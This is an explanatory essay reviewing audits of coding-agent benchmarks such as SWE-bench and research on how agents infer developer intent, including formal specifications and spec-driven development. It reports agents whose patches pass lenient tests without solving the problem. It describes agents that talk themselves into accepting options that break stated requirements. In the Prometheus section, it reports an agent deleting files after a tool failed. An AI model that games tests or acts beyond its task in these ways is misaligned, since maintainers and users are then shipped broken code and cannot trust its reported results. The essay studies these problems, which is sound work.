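OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task, and they found 249. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The flaws were mostly of four kinds, which the age check can illustrate:

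| Flaw | Example in the age check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call a function named `is_adult`, which the request never mentions | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified request | The tests expect a record of every refusal, which nobody asked for | Patches that do what was asked fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests cover only ages 17, 18 and 30 | Wrong patches pass |
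| Misleading request | The request says "over 18", but the tests accept 18 | Patches that follow the request fail |

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents judged it to be the main flaw in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts a wrong patch leaves no failure to investigate.

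The essay *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a smaller audit that avoided this problem by choosing its 100 tasks at random. Its author examined them with Claude's help and found overly lenient tests more often than overly strict ones. One task required the forum software NodeBB to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests supplied an email address. The audit's examples are easy to check, but its counts deserve less weight than those of OpenAI's engineers because it relied heavily on one model's judgement.

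In one example, the developers of a program called Flipt wrote an operator to check that a value is *not* in a list, but by mistake it checked that the value *is* in the list. Their tests contained the same mistake. One test expected the answer "false" when asked whether 3 was absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The developers later corrected the error, but the benchmark had copied the old tests, so an agent could pass only by reproducing the bug instead of doing what the developers meant.

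### Would maintainers accept a patch that passes?

These audits all examined the tests, whereas METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers about the patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a check. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for each request.

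The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ from each other or change their standards over time, so what "the developer wants" is not perfectly fixed even within one project. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

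After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Finishing touches explain only part of this gap, since the scores were still about half of the test scores when METR counted every patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

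The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches did not properly solve the problem in the issue, and some broke other code. In both cases the tests had checked too little. Other patches had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or did not follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

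METR's results probably exaggerate the problem for agents in ordinary use. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that agents cannot satisfy maintainers. The maintainers also judged old code without running the usual automatic checks, so they may have misjudged some patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, so maintainers may reject a quite different share of patches today.

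The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers had found overly strict tests in more than a third of the tasks they examined. Both results can be right, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged the particular patches that agents had written. A patch may fail an unfair test and also be wrong for other reasons.

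Better tests could catch many of the patches that left the problem unsolved or broke something else. They would help less with code quality. For example, a test could check that a patch for the Requests bug calls the project's existing helper function, but somebody would have to foresee that an agent might duplicate that function. The test would also reject any patch that didn't call the helper, even if there was a good reason not to.

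## How does an agent infer intent from a codebase?

An issue usually describes what went wrong for one user. To fix it, an agent has to work out what individual functions should do instead, and much of the evidence for that is in the surrounding code. In 2024, Roychoudhury's research group in Singapore built two agents to address this problem, AutoCodeRover and then SpecRover. General-purpose agents have since overtaken both, but SpecRover is still a useful illustration because it writes down each inference as a separate step.

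### Searching by class and method

Developers divide most large Python programs into classes, which group related functions known as methods. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2024) describes an agent that searches this structure instead of treating the project as a collection of text files. Its harness parses the code into a syntax tree, which records what each class and method contains, and gives the model seven search commands. These include commands to find a class by name, a method within a given class, or a snippet of code.

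The model searches in rounds. In each round it chooses its searches, reads the results and decides whether it understands the issue well enough. If not, it searches again, often using names it has just discovered. A search for a class returns only an outline of its methods, which keeps the text short. After at most ten rounds, a second agent writes the patch using the code collected so far.

In one task from the web framework Django, a user wanted the error message from a form field, `ModelChoiceField`, to include the invalid value. The model searched for that class and a similar one, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and guessed that a method named `clean` would do the checking. `ModelChoiceField` had no such method, but its outline listed two others that the issue had not mentioned. The model read both and found the one that raised the error. `ModelMultipleChoiceField` already included the invalid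 value in its message, so the model wrote a patch that did the same for `ModelChoiceField`. The patch passed the developers' tests.

Zhang and colleagues describe inferring intent from a codebase as gleaning a specification from the software's structure. The method works when the developers have already solved the same problem elsewhere in the project and want the same solution again.

With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The agent built by Yang and colleagues resolved 54, so the structured search made little difference to success, though it cut the cost per task from $2.51 to $0.43. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Removing structure-aware reading from an agent lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 7.8 points with Qwen3-32B and by 5.2 points with GPT-5-mini. Both are small models, and stronger ones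 may need the help less.

Over three runs, AutoCodeRover produced patches that passed the tests for 78 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues judged that it had a correct patch for 51 of them. Some of the overfitting patches, which passed the tests but were incorrect, followed a fix suggested in the issue report, although the developers later chose a different one. Others fixed only the faulty case the reporter had mentioned, while the developers fixed similar cases too.

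### SpecRover, step by step

AutoCodeRover gave its patch-writing agent the relevant code but no statement of what that code should do. SpecRover (Ruan et al.) added a short specification for each function.

In one scikit-learn issue, for example, a function for comparing two groupings crashed because `check_array` tried to convert labels such as "a" and "b" to numbers.

1. An agent writes a reproducer test, a short program that triggers the reported bug.
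2. A second agent searches the code in the same way as AutoCodeRover, using the issue, the test and the test's output. Here it settled on `check_array` as the place to make the change.
3. Whenever the search returns a piece of code, the agent also writes a summary of how that code ought to behave if the issue is to be resolved. It wrote that `check_array` should skip the conversion to numbers when the data contains non-numeric text.
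4. A third agent receives the location and the summary and writes a patch. `check_array` attempted the conversion in two places, and the first patch dealt with only one of them.
5. A reviewer agent runs the reproducer test before and after the patch, and reads the results together with the issue. It saw the same error again, traced it to the other conversion and sent the patch back with an explanation. The next patch covered both places.
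6. The harness runs the project's existing tests, known as regression tests, to check that the patch has not broken anything. If some fail, SpecRover tries again, up to three times.
7. If several candidate patches remain and all of them fail some regression test, a selection agent picks the one that best addresses the issue. This step exists because a correct patch sometimes has to break an old test, for example when it changes which inputs a function accepts.

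The reviewer does not assume that the reproducer test is right, because a model wrote the test too. In an issue from the algebra library SymPy, the generated test compared an object with a string containing the object's name. The two could never be equal, so the test would have failed every patch. The reviewer rejected the test and approved the patch, which was correct.

In the scikit-learn example, the summary in step 3 determined which function should handle the letters, which the user had not specified. Later steps were unlikely to change this choice, because the crash disappears whichever function handles them. Ruan and colleagues count the final patch as correct, and it still converts numbers stored in the general-purpose format, as the comment in the code requires. But if another function relied on `check_array` to reject letters, it would now receive them, and the regression tests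 would reveal this only if one of them covered that case.

### SpecRover's results in 2024

SpecRover resolved 19.3% of the full SWE-bench set and 31% of SWE-bench Lite, where AutoCodeRover had resolved 12.4% and 19%. Ruan and colleagues present this as an improvement of more than 50%, but AutoCodeRover used GPT-4, while SpecRover mainly used the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two other agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenDevin and Moatless Tools, resolved 26% and 26.7% of the Lite tasks. SpecRover's lead over them is four or five points, which may not all come from inferring intent because the three agents differ in many other ways. Ruan and colleagues did not test SpecRover without its function summaries, so their results do not isolate what the summaries contributed.

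Of the 93 patches that passed the Lite tests, 56 (60%) were equivalent to the developers' own. AutoCodeRover's share had been 65%, though over three runs and with a different model. Stating the intent explicitly therefore did not clearly make a passing patch more likely to be correct.

The reviewer's verdicts were useful but unreliable. Among 119 tasks with a reproducer test, it accepted 52 patches, of which 26 were correct, and rejected another 16 correct patches. Half the patches would have been correct for a developer who read only the accepted ones, compared with about a third (42 of 119) for one who read them all.

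Ruan and colleagues also compared the inferred specifications with the titles of the developers' pull requests, and 72 of 101 covered a similar intent. The sample favours SpecRover because it includes only issues where SpecRover edited the same methods as the developers. A title is also an easy standard to meet, because it usually gives just the goal of a change. A summary can get that goal right and still be wrong about which function should handle the letters.

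These scores are now out of date. An improved version of SpecRover reached 46.2% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2024, and the best score on that benchmark was 79.2% by December 2025, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026).

### Were ambiguous issues to blame?

SpecRover failed on 207 of the Lite tasks. Ruan and colleagues classified 107 of these failures as cases with an ambiguous issue, 61 as edits in the wrong place and 39 as incorrect edits in the right place. In 26 of those 39, the approach was right but a detail was wrong. Unclear intent appears to account for more than half of the failures.

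The ambiguity label does not establish that an unclear issue caused SpecRover to fail, because the developers who vetted SWE-bench for OpenAI rated the issue text without seeing SpecRover's attempt. The three groups also do not overlap, so a task with an ambiguous issue counts only as ambiguous, even if SpecRover edited an unrelated file.

Ruan and colleagues do not report how many of SpecRover's 93 *successes* had ambiguous issues, so it is unclear how much ambiguity mattered. OpenAI's reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks they examined as underspecified. If the share in Lite is the same, 115 of its 300 issues are ambiguous, and SpecRover resolved only 8 of those against 85 of the other 185, which would make ambiguity look very damaging. If instead 180 of the issues were ambiguous, SpecRover would have resolved 73 of those and only 20 of the remaining 120, and ambiguity would look harmless.

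The 38% figure is the better guess, so ambiguous issues probably did fail more often. But better inference might not have prevented those failures. If a hidden test requires a name or message that appears nowhere in the issue or the code, an agent can't infer it.

### Pursuing rival guesses

SpecRover works from one interpretation of what each function should do. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdverIntent-Agent, which works from three. It prompts a model for the intent of the faulty code, then prompts it twice more for what the intent might be if the previous answer was wrong.

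One example is a short function named `countUpper`. It checks every second letter of a word, starting with the first, and counts those that are A, e, I, o or u. It fails one test, returning 0 for "aBCdEf" when it should return 1. A model proposed three intents for the function, which give different answers for some words.

| Proposed intent | "aBCdEf" (the test expects 1) | "AeioOU" (no existing test) |
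|---|---|---|
| Count all uppercase vowels | 1 | 3 |
| Count uppercase vowels among every second letter | 1 | 2 |
| Count vowels of either case among every second letter | 2 | 3 |

The tool then has the model write tests that use the same inputs for each intent but expect different outputs. If fewer than a third of the tests distinguish a new intent from the original, the tool discards it and asks for another. Finally, it writes patches for each intent and runs both the developers' tests and the new ones on them.

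The existing test rules out the intent that includes lowercase vowels, but it can't distinguish between the other two. The word "AeioOU" can, but only if someone knows that the correct answer is 2 rather than 3. AdverIntent-Agent can't tell which is correct, because it derived both expected answers from its own guesses. But it can describe the two intents to a developer in plain language, and choosing between those descriptions is easier than reviewing two patches.

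Ye and colleagues tested the tool with GPT-4o on Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs from 17 Java projects. In a random sample of 300 bugs, the first intent was right for 62%, and at least one of the three was right for 81.7%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o itself judged whether each intent matched one that a model had extracted from the developers' patch.

At least one intent was right for 245 of the same 300 bugs, but the extra intents raised the number of correct repairs only from 36 to 43. Either the intents were too general to guide a patch, or GPT-4o often could not write the code even with a correct statement of intent.

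The tool correctly repaired 77 bugs in the full collection when given only the faulty class, compared with 74 for the best earlier tool. When Ye and colleagues also supplied the faulty lines, it repaired 141. RepairAgent, an earlier agent that did not use rival intents, had repaired 164.

### Checking a repair plan against its evidence

A model can also misread good evidence. BRIEF, the planning tool from Su and colleagues, is designed to catch such mistakes before an agent acts on them. Its written plan covers the purpose of the faulty method, the documented rules, how the code violates them, the result each failing test requires, and where and in which direction to change the code.

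An assessor then compares the plan with the original documentation, tests and code. The assessor is a separate call to the same model, and it does not see the reasoning that produced the plan. It checks four things:

- whether evidence supports each claim
- whether the proposed locations fit the code
- whether the plan covers every failing test and known requirement
- whether the instructions are specific enough to follow

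If the plan fails, the model revises it, for up to three rounds of assessment. If no version passes, BRIEF discards the plan and the repair agent works without one. For a bug in the Closure compiler, the first plan cited a line of code that did not exist and covered only one of two failing tests. The assessor caught both errors, and the revised plan corrected them.

Su and colleagues added BRIEF to two existing repair agents, each with two models, and counted correct repairs among the 835 bugs in Defects4J.

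| Repair agent | Model | Without BRIEF | With BRIEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66 | 204 |
| RepairAgent | GPT-6-Luna | 59 | 256 |
| ReinFix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 192 | 309 |
| ReinFix | GPT-6-Luna | 203 | 327 |

These are large gains, and with GPT-6-Luna the average cost per bug also fell by about half or more. Assessing and revising the plans accounted for 40 of RepairAgent's 197 extra repairs with that model.

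The assessor's strictness depends heavily on the model. GPT-6-Luna approved plans for 813 bugs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 approved plans for only 246. But RepairAgent correctly repaired 65% of the bugs whose plans DeepSeek-V3.2 approved, compared with 31% for GPT-6-Luna.

The gains are likely to be smaller in practice for two reasons. BRIEF starts with both the faulty location and a failing test, and most new issues supply less than that. Defects4J is also old and public, so the models may have seen its fixes in training. To check for this, Su and colleagues tried 41 bugs that arose after DeepSeek-V3.2 was released. Correct repairs rose from 5 to 8 with RepairAgent and from 13 to 16 with ReinFix. They conclude that leaked fixes had little effect on the main results. But the relative gains were about a third of the same model's gains on the old bugs, and three extra repairs in each case are too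 few to settle the question.

### Do strong agents benefit from writing intent down?

RepairAgent repaired only 7–8% of its bugs without BRIEF, so it had plenty of room to improve. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a much stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified without help. The agent then had to write a formal specification of the intended behaviour and check its code against it before submitting a patch. It resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the specification language, so the extra step made no real difference.

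When Ma and colleagues gave the agent a correct specification instead, it resolved 94.0–96.2% of tasks. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since the agent resolved 88.2% when it received only those locations. The rest of the specification added about seven percentage points.

That seven-point gain probably overestimates what better inference of intent could achieve. Ma and colleagues wrote the supplied specifications with access to the developers' patch and the hidden tests, and made them strict enough that code satisfying them should also pass those tests. The gain therefore reflects both requirements that the agent could have worked out from the issue and the code, and requirements that only the tests contained. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large changes described in abstract proposals, has the same limitation. Three agents did substantially better when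 they also received a file tree and a description of the program's interfaces, but the benchmark's designers had taken both from the reference solution.

Differences between the agents may explain the contrast between BRIEF's gains and the null result for Claude Opus 4.8. A strong model probably makes most of these inferences while reading the code, and gains nothing from writing them out in a formal language. Opus 4.8 also often succeeded without a good written specification. When other models audited the specifications it had written for the tasks it resolved, about half failed.

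A different explicit step did help newer agents. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases where an agent considers an option that meets a stated requirement, then finds a reason to accept one that doesn't. Their method, SatisFix, has the agent list such choices with its reasons and check each one against the task description. Across five models and two harnesses, it raised the success rate by an average of 5.09% on the benchmark DeepSWE and 7.06% on a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro. Because the agents had already been given the requirement, the gain came from following it more consistently rather than from inferring intent.

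### Instruction files such as AGENTS.md

Developers can also write down for agents what the code leaves out. Many projects now contain a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which typically describes the project's layout, build and test commands, and coding conventions. The harness gives the file to the model at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

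Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each combination was tested with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated itself, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. Both kinds made agents take more steps, and the generated files raised costs by over 20%.

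The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar result with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was small, and Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

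Khatri then examined attempts that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than facts about the project. That distinction is not always clear. In one task, the developers wanted the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but one could equally call it a misunderstanding of what the developers wanted. Either way, the project's instruction file did not help.

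Neither experiment provides much evidence about files that supply intent the agent would otherwise lack. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the task descriptions because many of the originals were too vague to test, and the rewriting filled in much of what a file might have supplied. Both experiments also scored patches only by tests, which would not detect whether a patch followed the project's conventions. A file that gets an agent to follow those conventions could make its patches more acceptable to maintainers, who rejected some of the patches in METR's study for breaking them.

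The file for the opshin compiler did have one useful effect on how an agent worked. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. Khatri found this only after searching the data for explanations, and on only five tasks, so the result needs to be replicated.

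### Mistaking a bug for the intention

All of these methods use existing code as evidence of what its developers wanted, but when the code is faulty, some of that evidence is misleading. The function `countUpper` skips every second letter, which is deliberate, and its list of vowels mixes capitals with lowercase, which is a bug. Nothing in the loop shows which is which. The proposal to count all uppercase vowels treated both features as mistakes, while the proposal to count vowels of either case treated both as intended.

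The agent needs evidence from outside the faulty lines to choose between equally plausible intentions. Here the function's name suggests capitals, and the failing test confirms it. In one bug that Su and colleagues studied, from a Java library that reads command-line options, a comment described a check for conflicting options that the code below it did not perform. The comment showed what the developers had meant, and with a plan that included it, RepairAgent fixed the bug after previously running out of attempts.

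Strong models seldom mistake a bug for intended behavior when an issue has already pointed it out. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications from the issue and the unfixed code, and other models then tried to find faulty code that would satisfy those specifications. On average, they succeeded for only 3.9% of them. Far more of the specifications, 42.5%, covered too few of the functions that needed to change. AutoCodeRover's patches had a similar problem in 2024, fixing the case that the reporter mentioned but not the related ones.

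An agent can recognise that the reported behaviour is wrong and still assume that everything else in the code is intended. Suppose a shop owner complains that the website refuses 18-year-olds at checkout, and the `age > 18` condition that causes this also appears in the code for telephone orders. An agent that corrects only the checkout has understood the complaint but mistaken the bug in the telephone-order code for intended behaviour.

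The risk is greater when nobody has reported a problem. If the owner asks an agent to write tests for the existing age check, and the agent has only the code as evidence, it may well write a test that expects the shop to refuse an 18-year-old. The next agent will then see code and tests that agree. Human developers on the Flipt project likewise made the same mistake in an operator and its tests, so an agent comparing the two would have found no sign of a bug.

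## Can intent be written in a form a machine can check?

An agent that infers intent from faulty code may write tests that treat the fault as correct. One remedy is to state the intent separately from the code, precisely enough for a computer to compare the two. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls this *intent formalization* and thinks it will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or "merely more abundant".

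### Lahiri's case for formal specifications

Agents write code faster than people can read it, and the code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Lahiri concludes that human review is becoming a weaker safeguard and that specifications have to replace some of it. Tools for checking code against a specification have matured over decades, but few specifications have been available to them, and language models can now help write more.

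A developer doesn't have to specify everything. At the low-effort end of Lahiri's range, a few tests cover only the cases where programs written from the same request are likely to differ, such as a price of 2.5 in the rounding example. Logical conditions take more effort, so they suit code where mistakes have serious consequences. At the other end, a system called 3DGen uses complete specifications to generate parsers, which are programs that read data in a given format. AI agents translate the prose of published internet standards into a language for describing data formats, and a compiler turns that description into a parser that provably matches it. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

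An internet standard states intent unusually carefully, and few issues are written with similar care. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the research so far concerns small, self-contained functions. In maintenance, a specification must capture what should change and fit with everything that should stay the same, which Lahiri lists as an open problem. Lahiri also co-wrote much of the research the paper presents as evidence.

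### Judging a specification

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a model proposes the condition "the result is in ascending order". This is a *postcondition*, a condition on a function's input and output that must hold whenever the function finishes. Lahiri judges such a specification by two properties:

- *Soundness* means that the specification accepts correct behaviour. It is sound on a set of tests if it holds for every test's input and correct output.
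- *Completeness* means that it rejects wrong behaviour. To measure this, one replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and counts the share that the specification rejects.

For the input 2, 2, 1, the correct output is 1, 2, 2. Four wrong outputs are the unchanged list (2, 2, 1), the empty list, a list missing a number (1, 2), and a list that repeats the wrong number (1, 1, 2).

| Postcondition | Accepts 1, 2, 2? | Wrong outputs rejected |
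|---|---|---|
| Always true | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| The result is in ascending order | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| It is in ascending order and as long as the input | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| It is in ascending order and contains each number as often as the input does | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Each number is larger than the one before | No | 2 of 4 |

The proposed condition is sound but very incomplete. An empty list is in ascending order because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. So a function that ignored its input and returned an empty list would always satisfy the condition, and a verifier could prove that it did.

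Both measures depend on which examples are chosen. The last condition in the table would have passed as sound if the only test input had been 3, 1, 2, which has no repeated number. The condition about length would have scored three out of three if the output 1, 1, 2 had not been included.

People miss such gaps too. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two arrays share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But it did not require the result to include *every* shared element, so an empty list satisfied it. Lahiri reports that an automated completeness check caught this and several other errors that human labelling had missed. The method comes from *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), an earlier paper that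 proposed testing specifications.

### TiCoder: approving tests instead of writing them

Writing a test that separates two readings of a request requires someone to notice that there are two. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a tool, TiCoder, that automates the noticing:

1. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests from the same request.
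2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger.
4. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer. It can then ask about another test.

With ten candidate programs for rounding prices, a test that 2.5 becomes 3 might pass on five and fail on five, for a score of 5/5 = 1. A test that 2.4 becomes 2 would pass on all ten and score 0/10 = 0. TiCoder would correctly ask about 2.5. However, if all ten programs used Python's built-in rounding function, the test on 2.5 would also score 0, because the tool finds an ambiguity only when the model's candidate programs give different results.

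Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. In each of three short tasks, participants had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions. Those who saw only the suggestions judged them correctly 40% of the time, compared with 84% for those who first approved or rejected two tests using TiCoder. Participants using TiCoder took no longer and reported less mental effort.

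A second version of TiCoder asked participants to supply the correct output themselves. They judged 64% correctly, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Recognising the right answer was apparently easier than producing it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that gave the answer as 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

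The study was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks where the generated tests would expose some of the faulty suggestions. They also ran a larger experiment on 591 short Python problems, in which the reference solution supplied the answers instead of a user. After five answers, GPT-4-turbo's success rate on one of the two problem sets rose from 70% to 83% with approvals and rejections, and to 86% with corrected outputs. For 87% of those problems, at least one of the model's 100 attempts was right, so the answers were enough to pick out a correct program almost every time the model had produced one.

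The gain with corrected outputs averages about 33 percentage points across all seven models in the results table, although the figure in the abstract is 46. Fakhoury and colleagues call these results an upper bound for real users, since a reference solution never gives a wrong answer.

### Turning comments into postconditions

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had three models write postconditions for 164 Python functions from descriptions of the functions. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test, with an average of 775 tests per function. To measure completeness, they collected wrong programs and calculated the share that violated the postcondition on at least one test.

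GPT-4, the best of the three models, worked from two kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt asked for | Correct postconditions | Wrong programs that a correct one rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The function's whole behaviour | 63% | 85% |
| One aspect of its behaviour | 77% | 52% |

Postconditions that checked less were more often correct but caught fewer wrong programs. With the second prompt, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct postcondition in ten attempts for 158 of the 164 functions (96%). This figure overstates how useful the postconditions were, because a correct one can check almost nothing. The most common kind checked only the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, and rejected 27% of the wrong programs.

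Endres and colleagues then tested the models' postconditions on 525 real bugs from Defects4J, and the postconditions caught 64 of them. A bug counted as caught if a postcondition held for the fixed code on all the tests and failed for the faulty code on at least one. In one case, a function that wraps help text produced lines that were too long. The comment above the function gave the number of characters to display per line, and GPT-4 turned this into a postcondition that no line may exceed that width.

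Daikon, an older tool, infers conditions from program runs rather than comments, so it tends to record whatever the program does. Endres and colleagues ran it on 101 bugs that the models or another tool had caught. For three of them, it produced a condition that exposed the bug, but two of those conditions were wrong.

Catching 64 bugs is less useful than it sounds because the researchers already had the fixed code. When GPT-4 could see the faulty function, 73% of its postconditions compiled but only 39% were correct. Nearly half of those that compiled would therefore have failed on correct code, and a developer without the fix would have had to work out which ones. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so newer ones would probably do better.

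### Prometheus and the known fix

SpecRover wrote its inferred specifications in prose. *Project Prometheus* describes a repair system that writes them as scenarios a computer can run. It has three stages:

1. An agent running on Gemini 3.0 Pro reads the failure report and the code, finds the cause of the bug and writes the missing requirement as a set of scenarios. One for the age check might read "Given a buyer aged 18, when the buyer checks out, then the shop accepts the order."
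2. A second agent runs the scenarios on the faulty program, where they must fail, and on the developers' *fixed* program, where they must pass. If they don't, the first agent tries again.
3. A third agent, running on Qwen-3.0-Coder, uses the scenarios to write a patch.

The third agent repaired 520 of 680 bugs from Defects4J without scenarios. It then repaired 119 of the remaining 160 with scenarios, for a total of 639 (94%).

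The second stage uses the correct fix, which nobody has for a new bug. The paper therefore calls its result a "theoretical upper bound". The harness also took the name of the file to edit from the benchmark's record of the fix. A developer could not expect a 94% success rate from the system. The 94% is not a strict upper bound either, since some bugs needed changes to more than one file.

It is also hard to tell how many of the 119 extra repairs were due to correct requirements. Each of those bugs had already had one failed attempt, and a second attempt without scenarios would probably have fixed some of them, but the experiment had no control for this. The scenarios also came from a different model that had diagnosed the bug, so the repair agent may have benefited from the diagnosis as well as the requirement. In one case the agent didn't need to run the requirement at all. The software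 for running scenarios failed and the agent deleted the files, but it still wrote a patch identical to the developers' own.

The paper suggests that, in practice, developers could review the scenarios instead. This is plausible, since most scenarios would be under ten lines, but the experiment did not test it. Another suggestion is to check only that a scenario fails on the faulty program. That would remove some bad requirements, but a scenario that expects the shop to accept a 17-year-old buyer also fails on the condition `age > 18`, so it would pass the check.

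### Proving the wrong program correct

No algorithm can establish that a specification matches what the user wants, because the user's intent is informal. Suppose someone writes the specification "the shop accepts a buyer exactly when the buyer's age is over 18". The faulty code does this, so a verifier would prove that it meets the specification for every possible age, even though it rejects 18-year-olds and the owner wants to sell to them.

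Measuring a specification's soundness and completeness requires outputs that someone knows to be correct. Benchmarks take these from a reference solution, and Prometheus relied on the developers' fix. For a new request, the user has to supply them, and Lahiri accepts that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is right.

Users can get it wrong as well, as half of the participants did with the missing number. Formal notation adds to the difficulty. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarises a September 2025 seminar of specialists at which Cunha described a large study of students learning Alloy, a formal specification language. When a student's specification is wrong, the teaching software shows a counterexample. None of the hints in the study, including counterexamples, affected how much the students retained, and only hints that pointed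 to the exact location of the error helped them at the time. Many people who use coding agents have even less training in formal notation than these students.

Asking users about concrete cases, as TiCoder does, is therefore the more promising way to involve them, though each answer settles only one case. Having an agent write the whole specification looks riskier. Castillo-Effen told the same seminar about AI agents that had to develop specifications for search-and-rescue drones. The agents lost track of context and committed to details too early, and Castillo-Effen calls the well-formed documents they produced "specifictions".

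### Spec-driven development in practice

Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit take a looser approach called *spec-driven development*. Before any coding, the developer and the agent write a series of documents in ordinary prose, typically a specification, a design and a list of tasks. The agent then writes code based on them. A computer can't check these documents mechanically, so Lahiri regards the practice as a complement to formalization.

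Most claims about the benefits of spec-driven development come from the companies that make the tools. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest independent evidence. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed discussions on Reddit. They also found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects and studied 266 active ones closely.

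Most of the practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit compared working from specifications with direct prompting and found that specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) and took about twice as long. The team reported, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

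Practitioners mostly use the method for new features, which account for an estimated 82% of the specifications in the 266 projects. For bugs and small changes, they tend to skip it and prompt the agent directly. Even a clear benefit would therefore be weak evidence that the method helps with repair, where the agent has to work out what existing code is for.

The tools' makers generally advise keeping implementation details out of the specification, but a language model classified 77.6% of the sampled specifications as containing them. Some practitioners add details because they do not trust the agent with a difficult part, and others because the agent cannot infer the team's internal rules. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these details go out of date when developers reorganise the code, even if the intended behaviour has not changed.

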